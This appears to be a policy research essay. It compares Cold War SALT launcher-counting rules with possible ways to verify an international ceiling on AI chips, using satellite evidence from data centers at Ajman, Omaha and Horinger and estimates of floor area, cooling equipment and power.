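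Critics were suspicious because the new structures looked so much like missile silos. According to the Heritage Foundation, they were cylindrical, with doors that could be blown away and the kind of suspension equipment found in launchers. Critics worried most that the Soviets could convert the structures into working launchers with little warning.

The two governments discussed the silos in 1975 and 1976. The United States closed the matter in early 1977, having concluded that the silos were "currently used as launch control facilities". The State Department repeated this conclusion in its 1978 report. Even the Heritage Foundation thought it implausible that the Soviets would risk installing 150 illegal missiles knowing that satellites would see them. It objected that the report did not establish whether the Soviets had dismantled their old control posts. If they had not, the new silos might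 have had some other purpose.

The Soviet explanation was probably true, but confirming it took almost four years of the agreement's five-year term. Satellites had detected the construction early, as the agreement's supporters had promised, but could not show what it was for. The wording "currently used" also did not rule out a different use later.

Other complaints were easier to settle. By 1976 the Soviets should have dismantled 51 launchers to compensate for new submarine tubes, but they were late in dismantling 41 of them. They admitted this before the Americans raised it, and agreed to start no more sea trials of missile submarines until they had caught up. In early 1977 the United States saw a large net over a silo being converted at a test range and objected that the net could hide a change in the silo's dimensions. The Soviets denied that the agreement applied, but later removed the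 net.

### How SALT II answered

SALT II kept the launcher as its basic unit but also counted bombers. It limited each side to a combined total of 2,400, which would fall to 2,250 in 1981. Within this total, each side could have at most 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles, including at most 820 for ICBMs. Launchers for MIRVed missiles and bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles could together number at most 1,320.

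SALT II's negotiators needed a way to tell which launchers held MIRVed missiles without looking inside them, so they counted by type. Once a side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, and so did every launcher of a type tested for launching it. The treaty also froze the number of warheads on each existing type of ICBM at the highest number tested by May 1979. If the bus, the part of the missile that releases the warheads, went through the manoeuvre for a release during a test, that counted as a release even if no warhead left it. This stopped either side from practising with more warheads than the limit by keeping some on board.

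This worked because missile tests were visible. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), by two Ohio State University researchers who thought the treaty was verifiable, describes how radars on land and on ships could detect the warheads and track the bus. Lowenthal cites Defense Secretary Harold Brown's estimate that a new missile needed 20 to 30 tests before anyone could rely on it. AI chips have no equivalent visible test, since a company can test a new chip indoors.

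The type rule could greatly overcount warheads. The United States had tested Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with three, and promised in the treaty not to exceed three. By Lowenthal's figures, counting each of the 550 missiles at its tested maximum would have given 3,850 warheads instead of 1,650. He doubted that either side could accept such a promise under a treaty with much lower limits, where a few hidden warheads would matter more.

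At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile areas in Ukraine, the silos looked alike, so satellite images could not show which ones held MIRVed missiles. The negotiators accepted an overcount, and the treaty counted all of the silos as MIRVed, whatever they held. To avoid another overcount, it required new or converted launchers for MIRVed missiles to look different from other launchers, although it exempted construction programs already under way.

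SALT II dealt with spare missiles by keeping them away from the silos. It barred the parties from storing more than the normal one ICBM per launcher at launch sites, and from supplying the surrounding areas with more than was needed for maintenance, training and replacement. It also barred them from developing, testing or deploying rapid-reload systems. It did not limit production, so either side could still stockpile missiles elsewhere, but moving them to the silos would take time and might be visible.

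Several other provisions answered complaints from the SALT I years:

- A silo's internal volume could grow by no more than 32 percent. This is almost exactly what a 15 percent increase in diameter alone produces (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and it ruled out the reading of the old rule that allowed 52 percent.
- A heavy missile was now one that exceeded the heaviest existing light missile in launch weight or payload. That light missile was the SS-19, so the treaty accepted the missile that had caused the dispute and used it as the boundary.
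- The Soviets agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16. A protocol lasting until the end of 1981 banned the deployment of all mobile ICBMs.
- Neither side could have more launchers under construction than its normal schedule required, which addressed the worry about submarines that the Soviets might build and not launch.
- Neither side could put shelters over its silos if they impeded verification.

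The treaty also replaced the American estimate of Soviet launchers with agreed numbers, which the two sides would update twice a year.

The new limits were loose where the growth was fastest. The Soviet Union had 752 launchers for MIRVed missiles in June 1979 and could add 448 more. It could have legally gained about 2,500 warheads by replacing single-warhead missiles with SS-19s on land and its newest MIRVed missile at sea. The Senate never ratified the treaty, but both sides largely observed it until 1986. The Soviet total still rose from 6,700 at the end of 1979 to almost 10,000 at the end of 1985, by Norris and Cochran's count.

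### Two judgments of SALT I

Raymond Garthoff's encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* comes close to the view that SALT I channelled the arms race into warheads. Garthoff explains that the start of the talks slipped by about a year after the Soviet-led occupation of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and that the United States successfully tested MIRVs in the meantime. The negotiators then left MIRVs unrestricted, which he thinks seriously undercut the limits on launchers. He concludes that the Interim Agreement "was not significant as an arms control measure". The Heritage Foundation went further and argued that the Soviet Union had used the agreement to legitimise a build-up it had already begun.

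The word "channelled" suggests that the agreement caused the growth in warheads, and the dates don't support that. The United States deployed its first MIRVed missiles 21 months before the signing. The Mershon Center paper estimates that a major weapons program takes at least ten years from research to deployment. If that is even roughly right, the missiles the Soviets deployed from 1974 were in the works well before 1972. SALT I's serious failing was instead that it didn't stop a development already under way on both sides.

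The other view is that SALT I provided a cap that both sides could check and later treaties could build on. Garthoff also holds this view, crediting the SALT agreements with bridging the period until the START treaties of the early 1990s. Lowenthal explains why those treaties could not simply count warheads instead of launchers. If a country removed missiles but kept the silos, it could secretly put missiles back. A limit on missiles or warheads therefore still required the parties to destroy launchers, and the SALT years had produced procedures for doing so. For a silo, these included cutting the cables, blowing up the structure and filling it with dirt.

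The later launcher limits also affected deployed forces. In 1985 the White House retired a missile submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, to stay within SALT II's ceiling on MIRVed missiles, even though the treaty was not legally in force.

A cap on launchers becomes more valuable as each launcher carries more warheads, which is easy to overlook at first. Without a limit, five more years at the old Soviet rate of 200 ICBMs a year would have meant 1,000 more silos. Filling them with SS-19s would have added 6,000 warheads, nearly as many as the whole Soviet strategic force had in 1979. Nobody knows whether the Soviets would have built that many, and the cost of MIRVs might have slowed them down. But the limit did hold down the number of launchers, which is multiplied by the warheads on each to give the total.

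Revising the counting rules took seven years, from the signing of SALT I in 1972 to the signing of SALT II in 1979. Soviet warheads rose to 2.6 times their 1972 level in that time, and SALT II never formally took effect. A ceiling on AI chips would need a faster way to revise its counting rules if the performance of each chip, or the number of chips that fit in a data hall, grew more quickly than warheads did.

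## Server halls: the Ajman site in the United Arab Emirates

The server hall is the part of a data center most like a missile silo, because it is a large, fixed structure that houses what a treaty would limit. A treaty could limit chips by capping the number of halls in a country or their total floor area. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) tests how much of a hall's construction an analyst can follow in public satellite images. One of its two cases is a site in Ajman, where Khazna Data Centers, the region's largest data center builder, is constructing its biggest facility.

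### The company's account and the images

In an October 2024 press release, *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW*, Khazna said it would complete a 100,000-square-metre facility with 20 data halls of 5 MW each in 15 months. The UAE government said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Fifteen months from the announcement would end in January 2026, so the two dates are consistent only if work had started between April and June 2024. It may have, since the Federation's earliest image, from May 3, 2024, already shows two fenced construction yards with vehicles and materials, before anyone had announced a data center there.

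An image from October 14, the day before the announcement, shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image from November shows that the line was the start of a paved road. Khazna's statement that it had broken ground was accurate.

Khazna next announced, on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were "now complete", according to TradeArabia. MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* repeated the claim. But the Federation's image from April 3, 18 days before the announcement, shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across the eastern part of the building. Later images show that on May 28 and June 10 workers were still laying what look like concrete slabs over the foundation layer. The thin metal supports were only nearing completion on August 22, four months after the announcement, and part of the eastern end was still exposed.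 Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation allows, but no steel frame of the whole building existed in April.

The same announcement moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026, which the Federation considers realistic. By November 13, 2025, after the original opening date had passed, work on the roof was well advanced. In February 2026 the Uptime Institute, a company that sets standards for data centers, issued a certificate covering only the building's plans. According to its *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents* (2026), the 100 MW is IT power.

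Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, whereas a state evading a ceiling would want to hide its own. An analyst who knew where to look could use the images to detect exaggeration or concealment equally well.

### Telling a hall from a warehouse

A data hall is usually the largest building on its site, with a flat or gently sloping roof that is often pale. Many warehouses also fit this description, so the Federation's analyst looks for the outdoor cooling and power equipment of a data center. If only trucks and loading bays are visible, the building is probably a warehouse.

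These signs vary between countries and designs. In hot, dry places such as the UAE, the substation may be indoors, and water-cooled chillers usually are. Nearby equipment can also belong to someone else. At Ajman, a utility company's power station stood just northwest of the plot before the hall existed, so it was not evidence of what Khazna was building.

How much an analyst can recognise depends on the image's resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers:

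- At 10 metres, free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land, the outline of a site and large roofs.
- At 50 centimetres, an analyst can identify the main outdoor equipment, including substations, generators and cooling towers.
- At 30 centimetres or finer, the small fans on air-cooled chillers become distinct enough to count.

A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, which matters to a researcher but not to a government. Cloud cover is harder to overcome, though it is less of a problem in Ajman than in a rainy region.

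The Federation doubts that analysts could find a large data center from images alone, because the buildings are too generic. Discoveries so far support this. Epoch AI found Amazon's halls in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon had data centers there. Its researchers searched the county for freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They would have had neither clue if the builder had avoided publicity and used an unfamiliar design.

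In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because they show little about the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. The Federation accepts that cameras cannot see the chips, but replies that images taken during construction can show how the builders have prepared the floor for racks, and that an analyst might estimate the number of rows from this. Even a correct estimate would not show what each rack contains, which matters much more than it used to.

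### How much warning construction gives

The Federation divides construction into eight stages that an analyst can track:

1. site clearing
2. data hall planning
3. foundation work
4. steel framing
5. roofing
6. cladding
7. ventilation, substations and cooling
8. commissioning

Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. A rival would get less warning than that, because the project exists only on paper at first and the equipment that distinguishes a data center from a warehouse arrives in the seventh stage. At Ajman, an observer who had missed the announcements could have watched a large building go up for a year and a half without being sure of its purpose. Workers were still building the roof in November 2025, so the identifying equipment would probably have appeared no more than about 13 months before the December 2026 completion date.

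Khazna may have built faster since then. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), Khazna executive Greg Jasmin says that within about 12 months of announcing a project in Abu Dhabi, two 100 MW buildings were enclosed, with equipment on the roofs and installation under way inside. The steel claim at Ajman is a reason to treat this cautiously. Jasmin attributes part of the speed to Khazna having bought hundreds of pieces of equipment early and kept them in weatherproof storage on site. Any builder can do that, and it shortens the stage in which the building becomes recognisable.

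At their old rate, the Soviets could have added 100 silos in about six months, but new silos were easier to recognize as violations than server halls are. Digging one was itself a violation, and a deep concrete shaft in a missile field has far fewer innocent uses than a large shell in an industrial district. Even so, the disputed silos of 1973 probably had an innocent use. Missing a server hall also matters more than missing a silo, because a silo added one launcher to a Soviet force of about 2,350, while a building the size of Ajman can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

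### Floor area as the counted item

Floor area is easy to measure from above, at least for a one-storey building, and in conventional data centers it gives a rough idea of power. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) studied 403 large American sites in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. The median was between 1.5 and 1.6 kW of total facility power per square metre of building floor, whatever the climate. For 100,000 square metres, this gives 150 to 160 MW. Ajman would probably need 120 to 140 MW, including cooling and other loads, so the estimate would be somewhat too high.

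Individual sites differ much more than the medians. Among the 276 data centers in regions with hot summers, the middle half ranged from 1.16 to 2.10 kW per square metre, which would put Ajman between 116 and 210 MW. Guidi and colleagues estimated power more accurately with a statistical model that added climate and grid region to floor area. In one test, its average error was about 8 MW on sites that averaged 40 MW. They caution that the accuracy depended on how they split the data, and they used the model only to fill in six missing values. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) also uses floor space only as a fallback, when there is no usable figure for a site's reported power or number of racks.

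Khazna's figure of 100,000 square metres is ambiguous. The company gave it as the size of the facility, but MEED's *Construction begins on Khazna data centre in Ajman* (2024) describes the project as covering an area of that size, which could mean the whole plot. A treaty would have to choose whether to measure the plot, the roof, the total floor area or the rooms that hold servers.

A more serious problem is that a rack's power now has little to do with the space it occupies. In a 2026 survey by Bizo and Davis of the Uptime Institute, 69 percent of respondents reported less than 10 kW per rack and only 3 percent reported 50 kW or more. The institute's *UII Update 495* (2026) also puts typical racks near 10 kW. AI racks draw far more. For Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, the computer maker Lenovo lists 118 kW of liquid-cooled and 18 kW of air-cooled power. For the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, Supermicro's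 *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes cooling for 227 kW per rack. Nvidia's planned Kyber rack may reach 600 kW, according to Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks*, a company blog post and the weakest of these sources.

Suppose a 5 MW hall was laid out for 500 ordinary 10 kW racks. The table shows what would happen if the owner replaced them.

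| Type of rack | Power per rack | Racks that 5 MW can run | Power needed to fill all 500 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 10 kW | 500 | 5 MW |
| GB300 NVL72 (Lenovo) | 136 kW | 36 | 68 MW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (Supermicro) | 227 kW | 22 | 114 MW |
| Kyber (Introl) | up to 600 kW | 8 | 300 MW |

At 10 kW per rack, each of the hall's 500 rack places has enough power for about five GB300 chips, or 2,500 in total. Filled with GB300 racks of 72 chips each, the hall would hold 36,000, and twenty such halls would hold 720,000. The real number would be lower, because dense racks need cooling and power equipment beside them, but the floor would still have room for many times more chips than the electricity supply could run. An owner of data halls would have far more spare room than the Soviets had when they fitted the SS-19 into old silos. A cap on floor area would therefore hardly limit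 the number of chips until the owner had brought in many times the original power.

Power gives a tighter but still inexact limit. Supermicro's blueprint fits 1,152 Vera Rubin chips, in 16 racks, into 5 MW. It provides 227 kW of cooling per rack, which implies that the racks draw up to 3.6 MW, with the rest left for other equipment. Twenty halls on this plan would hold 23,040 chips. Nvidia's own design fits 40,000 of the same chips in a 100 MW site. At Nvidia's stated 8-bit performance, the two plans come to about 204,000 and 354,000 H100e. These totals are between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2, which has roughly ten times the power.

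Floor area is an even poorer guide to performance. The GB200 and Vera Rubin racks both hold 72 GPUs, yet Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin could train a very large model in the same time with a quarter as many GPUs. An owner could replace GB200 racks with Vera Rubin racks without adding floor area or chips. The number of chips also depends on the definition, since Nvidia first sold this rack as the Vera Rubin NVL144, apparently counting the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately. The area of the server halls also gives no indication of how many chips the owner still has in a warehouse.

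### Reusing existing buildings

A limit on new halls also works only if new chips need new halls. The Federation points out that smaller data centers can go into existing commercial or industrial buildings. xAI put a very large one, Colossus, in a former factory in Memphis. A conversion skips most of the first six construction stages, leaving a satellite only the cooling and power equipment to detect, which the owner may add only a few months before the chips start running.

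Existing data centers are a harder case because they already have that equipment. Guidi and colleagues studied 403 American sites but could not tell which ran AI and which ran ordinary cloud services. The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW, or about 16,000 MW in total, more than a hundred times what Ajman would need. If an owner replaced ordinary servers with AI chips and stayed within the existing power supply, ordinary satellite images might show little more than delivery trucks. The Federation suggests trying thermal satellites, the newest of which can resolve 3.5 metres, but 5 MW of AI chips give off about as much heat as 5 MW of ordinary servers.

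Switching to liquid cooling might reveal a conversion if it required new outdoor equipment, but it does not always require any. Supermicro offers a "sidecar" that stands next to the rack and transfers heat from the liquid to the room's air, so some halls could install the new racks and keep their existing cooling equipment.

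## Cooling equipment: Google's Omaha site

The amount of cooling equipment should track the number of chips more closely than floor area does. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and they fail if the heat stays in the building. Much of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test case for counting visible infrastructure, because a permit records the size of its cooling system. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, land clearing began in November 2021, and by mid-2026 three buildings were probably in operation, with 237 MW of IT power between them. They run Google's TPU chips. An estimate of the site's computing capacity starts from the fans on its cooling equipment and becomes less reliable with each step.

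### From fans to megawatts

An analyst first has to identify the type of equipment. In a *cooling tower*, a large fan pulls air past trickling warm water. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. An *air-cooled chiller* is a refrigeration machine that uses many smaller fans to blow outdoor air over coils. The chillers at Abilene, Texas, have 24 fans each. Evaporation carries away a lot of heat, so a cooling tower can remove far more heat than dry equipment of the same size.

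Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models to them. The models predict how much heat a unit can remove from features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. A formula then converts heat into electric power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must also remove. Total cooling capacity should therefore fall between IT power and total facility power.

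One of the Omaha buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres in diameter. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. The permit states the capacity as a flow of water, 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

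The two results differ by less than 1 percent. However, the conversion assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower. If it cooled by 8°F, the same flow would carry away 169 MW. The match is good evidence that an analyst can work out the size of a cooling tower from above, but it doesn't show how much heat Google sends through the tower.

Epoch AI's timeline for the site puts the IT power of each Omaha building at 79 MW. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, the formula would give 175 to 210 MW of IT power for 210.5 MW of cooling. The timeline doesn't show the steps behind the lower figure. Google may have installed spare towers or sized them for the most humid days of a Nebraska summer, when water evaporates slowly. Epoch AI also used regulatory filings for this site, which a rival government might not have for a site it wanted to assess. An observer who had only the images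 and assumed the towers ran at nominal capacity could estimate more than 500 MW for three such buildings instead of 237 MW.

Spare cooling capacity would also make a cap on cooling equipment less restrictive. If the towers really can remove 210 MW of heat, Google could more than double the building's IT power without adding a fan, provided it could get the electricity.

### How far off the estimates can be

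Epoch AI publishes four kinds of evidence about its errors:

- Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's actual capacity can be up to twice the model's prediction, or as little as half of it, depending on how the operator runs it.
- In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right.
- Where it had some other reference value, such as IT power worked out from a known number of chips, the model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that value.
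- In a further analysis, 80 percent of IT power estimates were within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure.

The range of 77 to 118 percent overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was originally bigger, and Epoch AI then tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. The range therefore shows how well the model fits sites that Epoch AI already knew about, and its errors at an unfamiliar site could be larger. The factor of 1.4 is a safer guide. For an estimate of 100 MW, it means the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW, with a one in five chance that it lies outside that range.

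An error of this size would make it hard to accuse anyone over a single site, but a national total could be much more accurate. If a country had 50 sites of equal size and the errors were independent, overestimates would largely cancel underestimates, and the total would usually be within about 10 percent of the truth. But the errors may not be independent. A company that installs a lot of spare cooling at one site probably does so at all of them, and a government that wanted to cheat could choose a cooling design that the model underestimates and use it everywhere.

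Other evidence can narrow the range for a single site. Epoch AI had six figures for the total facility power of each building at Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The highest figure was 29 percent above that, even though Abilene is one of the best documented AI sites in the world.

Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors than these. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers. As far as anyone knows, Microsoft was not trying to mislead the analysts. They caught the mistake because the estimate was so implausible, and they might well have accepted it if the same confusion had produced an overestimate of only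 50 percent.

The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Under a limit stated in cooling units, these buildings would count for little or nothing, and any country could copy their design.

Cooling equipment at small sites looks ordinary. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify international AI agreements, estimates that a facility of 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs large cooling towers or chiller plants. Such equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so it would look out of place beside a building of 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100e, the equipment resembles that of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Three percent of American commercial buildings, containing 19 percent of commercial floor space, have central chillers.

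### From megawatts to chips

The analyst then divides IT power by the power each chip requires, including its share of the other computing equipment. Epoch AI splits that share into two factors. Server overhead covers the other components in an AI server, and IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Both are reasonably well known for a given type of server, but the analyst still has to know the type.

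The cooling towers don't show which chips a site uses, so Epoch AI relies on its estimates of chip ownership. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of v6e and v7 TPUs. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200. Epoch AI also uses less formal evidence. In a map entry quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, it concluded that 110,000 GB200 GPUs were running, based on turbines that looked connected, the lack of much construction around them and a tweet about it by Elon Musk.

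Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chip holdings come from its analysis of xAI's data centers, so using them to estimate what those data centers contain would be circular. Epoch AI says it relies only on ownership data that doesn't come from such analysis.

Even an analyst who knows the chip can misjudge computing power by a factor of two. Nvidia usually advertises performance "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. This doubles the number of operations but does not apply to most uses. Product names also cause confusion. A GB200 contains two B200 GPUs, but people in the industry who mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. A treaty that limited chips would therefore have to define "chip" more carefully than the industry does.

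### Filling 100 MW twice

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power. Its owner first fills it with H100s and later replaces them with B200s in GB200 NVL72 racks. Nvidia specifies 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, or 1,275 watts per chip, and 1,200 watts for each B200 alone. The table multiplies the H100 figure by Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.14 and the B200 figure by the combined factor of 1.74.

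| | H100 | B200 in GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|
| IT power per chip | 1,454 W | 2,088 W |
| Chips in 100 MW | 68,800 | 47,900 |
| 8-bit operations per second per chip, without sparsity | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Performance of one chip | 1 H100e | 2.53 H100e |
| Performance of the site | 68,800 H100e | 121,000 H100e |

The owner ends up with 30 percent fewer chips and 76 percent more performance. The site gives off the same heat as before, so it needs no more cooling capacity. Under a ceiling on chips, the change would count as a reduction of about 21,000 chips, despite the gain in performance.

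The B200 result, 1,210 H100e per megawatt, is close to the figures Epoch AI publishes for some of the largest new sites. Abilene has 1,019,000 H100e on 824 MW, or about 1,240 per megawatt, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has about 1,210. The similarity suggests the example is realistic, but it isn't independent confirmation, since Epoch AI uses the same formulas.

The errors in power and chip type multiply. If an observer estimated 100 MW from the cooling equipment, with an error of up to a factor of 1.4, and did not know which of the two chips was inside, the site's computing power could be anywhere from 49,000 to 169,000 H100e. The number of chips could be anywhere from 34,000 to 96,000, a slightly narrower range.

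### Five buildings at Omaha

Google has put different generations of chips into similar buildings at Omaha, so the site shows how much the contents of such buildings can differ. Epoch AI estimates the site's total performance each time a building opens, and subtracting the previous total gives the new building's contribution.

| Building | Start of operation | IT power | Performance added | H100e per MW |
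|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e | 5,080 |

Between mid-2026 and mid-2028, the site's computing performance would grow to 4.5 times its present level, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e, while its IT power would grow to 1.7 times its present level, from 237 to 395 MW. The fifth building would have ten times the performance of the first with the same IT power. MIRVs increased the load of an American submarine's missile tube by roughly the same factor.

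The last two rows are rather bold forecasts. In May 2026 the land for Buildings 4 and 5 was still empty, and Epoch AI expects the two buildings mainly because Google cleared enough ground for them. To match the forecasts, their chips would need around three times the performance per watt of those in Building 3. Estimates for finished buildings can change too. In an earlier version of the data, Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* put the first two buildings at 108,000 H100e. Epoch AI later cut this estimate by 19 percent, to 88,000, but left its estimate of their IT power at 158 MW.

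A cap on cooling towers would stop Google from adding Buildings 4 and 5. But Google could still fill the first three buildings with the type of chip meant for Building 4. At 3,850 H100e per megawatt, those three buildings would hold about 910,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI projects for all five.

Replacing the chips in a building is also cheaper than constructing a new one. In its cost model, Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion pays for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Epoch AI also finds that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed nearly flat. At those prices, refilling a 79 MW building would cost about $2.1 billion, compared with $3.0 billion for a new one. Google would lose the old chips' remaining value unless it sold them or used them elsewhere.

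### How fast performance per watt is growing

Two growth rates in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an overview of its research, give an idea of the recent trend. The record for computing performance at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If both continue, performance per watt at the record sites doubles about every 23 months:

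1 ÷ (1/7 − 1/10) ≈ 23 months

This figure is rough because the site with the most power doesn't always have the highest performance, and because the result is sensitive to rounding. Shifting the doubling times by half a month each, in opposite directions, can put the result anywhere from 17 to 36 months.

Over five years, the term of the SALT I Interim Agreement, sites under a fixed limit on cooling or power could become about six times as capable at the central rate of improvement, three times at the slowest rate, or eleven times at the fastest. Even the slowest rate would outpace the growth of Soviet warheads in the 1970s. The forecast for Omaha assumes faster progress than the central rate. At the central rate, with performance per watt doubling every 23 months from Building 3's level, the five-building site would reach about 625,000 H100e in 2028 instead of the forecast 904,000.

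The improvement in performance per watt also makes sites with a given computing capacity harder to find. At the B200's performance per watt, a 5 MW site, which is near the lower limit for cooling towers, holds about 6,000 H100e. At the level Epoch AI projects for Building 5, it would hold 25,000. An agreement that relied on cooling towers to reveal every site above 10,000 H100e would gradually begin to miss some, even if the satellites improved.

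### Chinese sites with different chips

Performance per watt differs between countries as well as between years. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a data center in Inner Mongolia with 221 MW of IT power, only 7 percent less than Omaha. The site appears to use Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and Epoch AI puts its performance at 123,000 H100e, 38 percent below Omaha's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers another site in the same region, with 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e. This second site has 18 percent of the IT power of Colossus 2, the highest-performing site in Epoch AI's data, but 7 percent of its performance.

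An equal ceiling on cooling capacity would therefore give the United States roughly twice as much computing performance as China, at least while China relied on its own chips. Chinese negotiators would presumably object and might ask for a higher ceiling, as the Soviet Union obtained for submarine missile tubes in 1972, but that would give China an advantage if its chips caught up.

It would also give the American side reason to worry about which chips were inside. Epoch AI is unsure who owns the chips at Bayin Ulanqab and names ByteDance only as a possibility. If the owner had filled the site with B200s instead, its 221 MW would support about 268,000 H100e, more than twice the current estimate, and the cooling equipment could look the same.

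At Horinger, cooling helps distinguish AI halls from ordinary ones. Epoch AI treats two of the campus's three zones as AI sites because only those two have enough cooling. But the equipment is built for a full hall, so it shows little about how many racks are empty. About 76 percent of the racks in the wider Horinger area are reportedly in use, so Epoch AI cuts the expected capacity of the buildings there by about a quarter. Without that report, it would have overestimated the number of chips by almost a third.

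Newer buildings usually provide more computing power per megawatt, but one under construction at Horinger is also expected to provide less. Epoch AI expects Building 6, due to open in early 2028, to use a newer Ascend chip and add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt, compared with 480 at the site today. A treaty therefore could not correct for progress by assuming that every new building is more efficient than the last.

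### Heim and Pilz's doubts

Heim and Pilz doubted in 2024 that satellite images could reveal much about the number of chips, their type or their power, but their 2023 study, *Compute at Scale*, had suggested that data centers might offer a way to monitor and regulate AI. *Compute at Scale* estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers of at least 10 MW, which was then large enough to host a major training run.

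Evidence since 2024 has weakened their doubt about power. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI argued that companies can hardly hide the chillers of a large AI site, and that analysts can combine images with permits and specifications to estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". The match at Omaha supports this claim for cooling capacity, but the claim is less convincing for electric power. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. The range includes the published figure, but it is wide enough to include almost any large site's power capacity.

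Heim and Pilz were also right that capacity differs from consumption. The Federation points out that an analyst can count fans but cannot measure their speed, and it treats its results as approximations of capacity rather than measurements of energy use. This matters less for a ceiling on installed chips, because an idle chip still counts toward the ceiling. It would matter a great deal for an agreement limiting how much computing a country does.

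The doubt about chip type still stands. The Federation claims only that satellites can verify visible construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI does identify chips, but it relies on sales records, company statements and other evidence from an industry that publishes a great deal. A government under a ceiling would have good reason to stop such publication, and a ban on concealment from satellites would not forbid that. The number of chips is also uncertain, because analysts have to divide a site's capacity by a per-chip figure that depends on the type.

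A count of cooling equipment is therefore most useful as a rough check on IT power at large sites. It gives the number of installed chips to within a factor of two or three when their type is unknown. Its estimates of performance over several years are less accurate than that, and it misses chips that a country owns but keeps in storage.

### When the towers appear

Cooling equipment arrives late in construction. At Omaha, Epoch AI saw three cooling towers beside Building 2 in July 2024 and judged the building operational by November 19, less than four months later. At Building 3, two towers had their fans by October 21, 2025, about eight months before the estimated start of operation. Epoch AI estimates that Building 3 more than doubled the site's performance.

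Close-up images can also show whether a building has started to run. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for coloured smears on the fans, which appear when the blades are turning because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. It also looked for water vapour above the towers. In March 2026, Building 1 had vapour, while Building 4 had none and still had a crane over it. By May 12, the fans on Building 4 were turning and cars were parked in front.

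Cooling towers and running fans help detect the first chips in a new building. They help less when an owner replaces old chips in a building already in use, because the towers are already there and the fans have been running for years.

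## Electric power: xAI's Colossus and the Rockdale bitcoin mine

Counting cooling equipment is an indirect way to find out how much power a data center has. A treaty could instead limit the power directly, in megawatts per site or per country. Large sites usually get their electricity through substations that satellites can see, and utilities keep records of the electricity they deliver. A fixed limit would still allow more computing as performance per watt improved, but it would apply to any type of chip.

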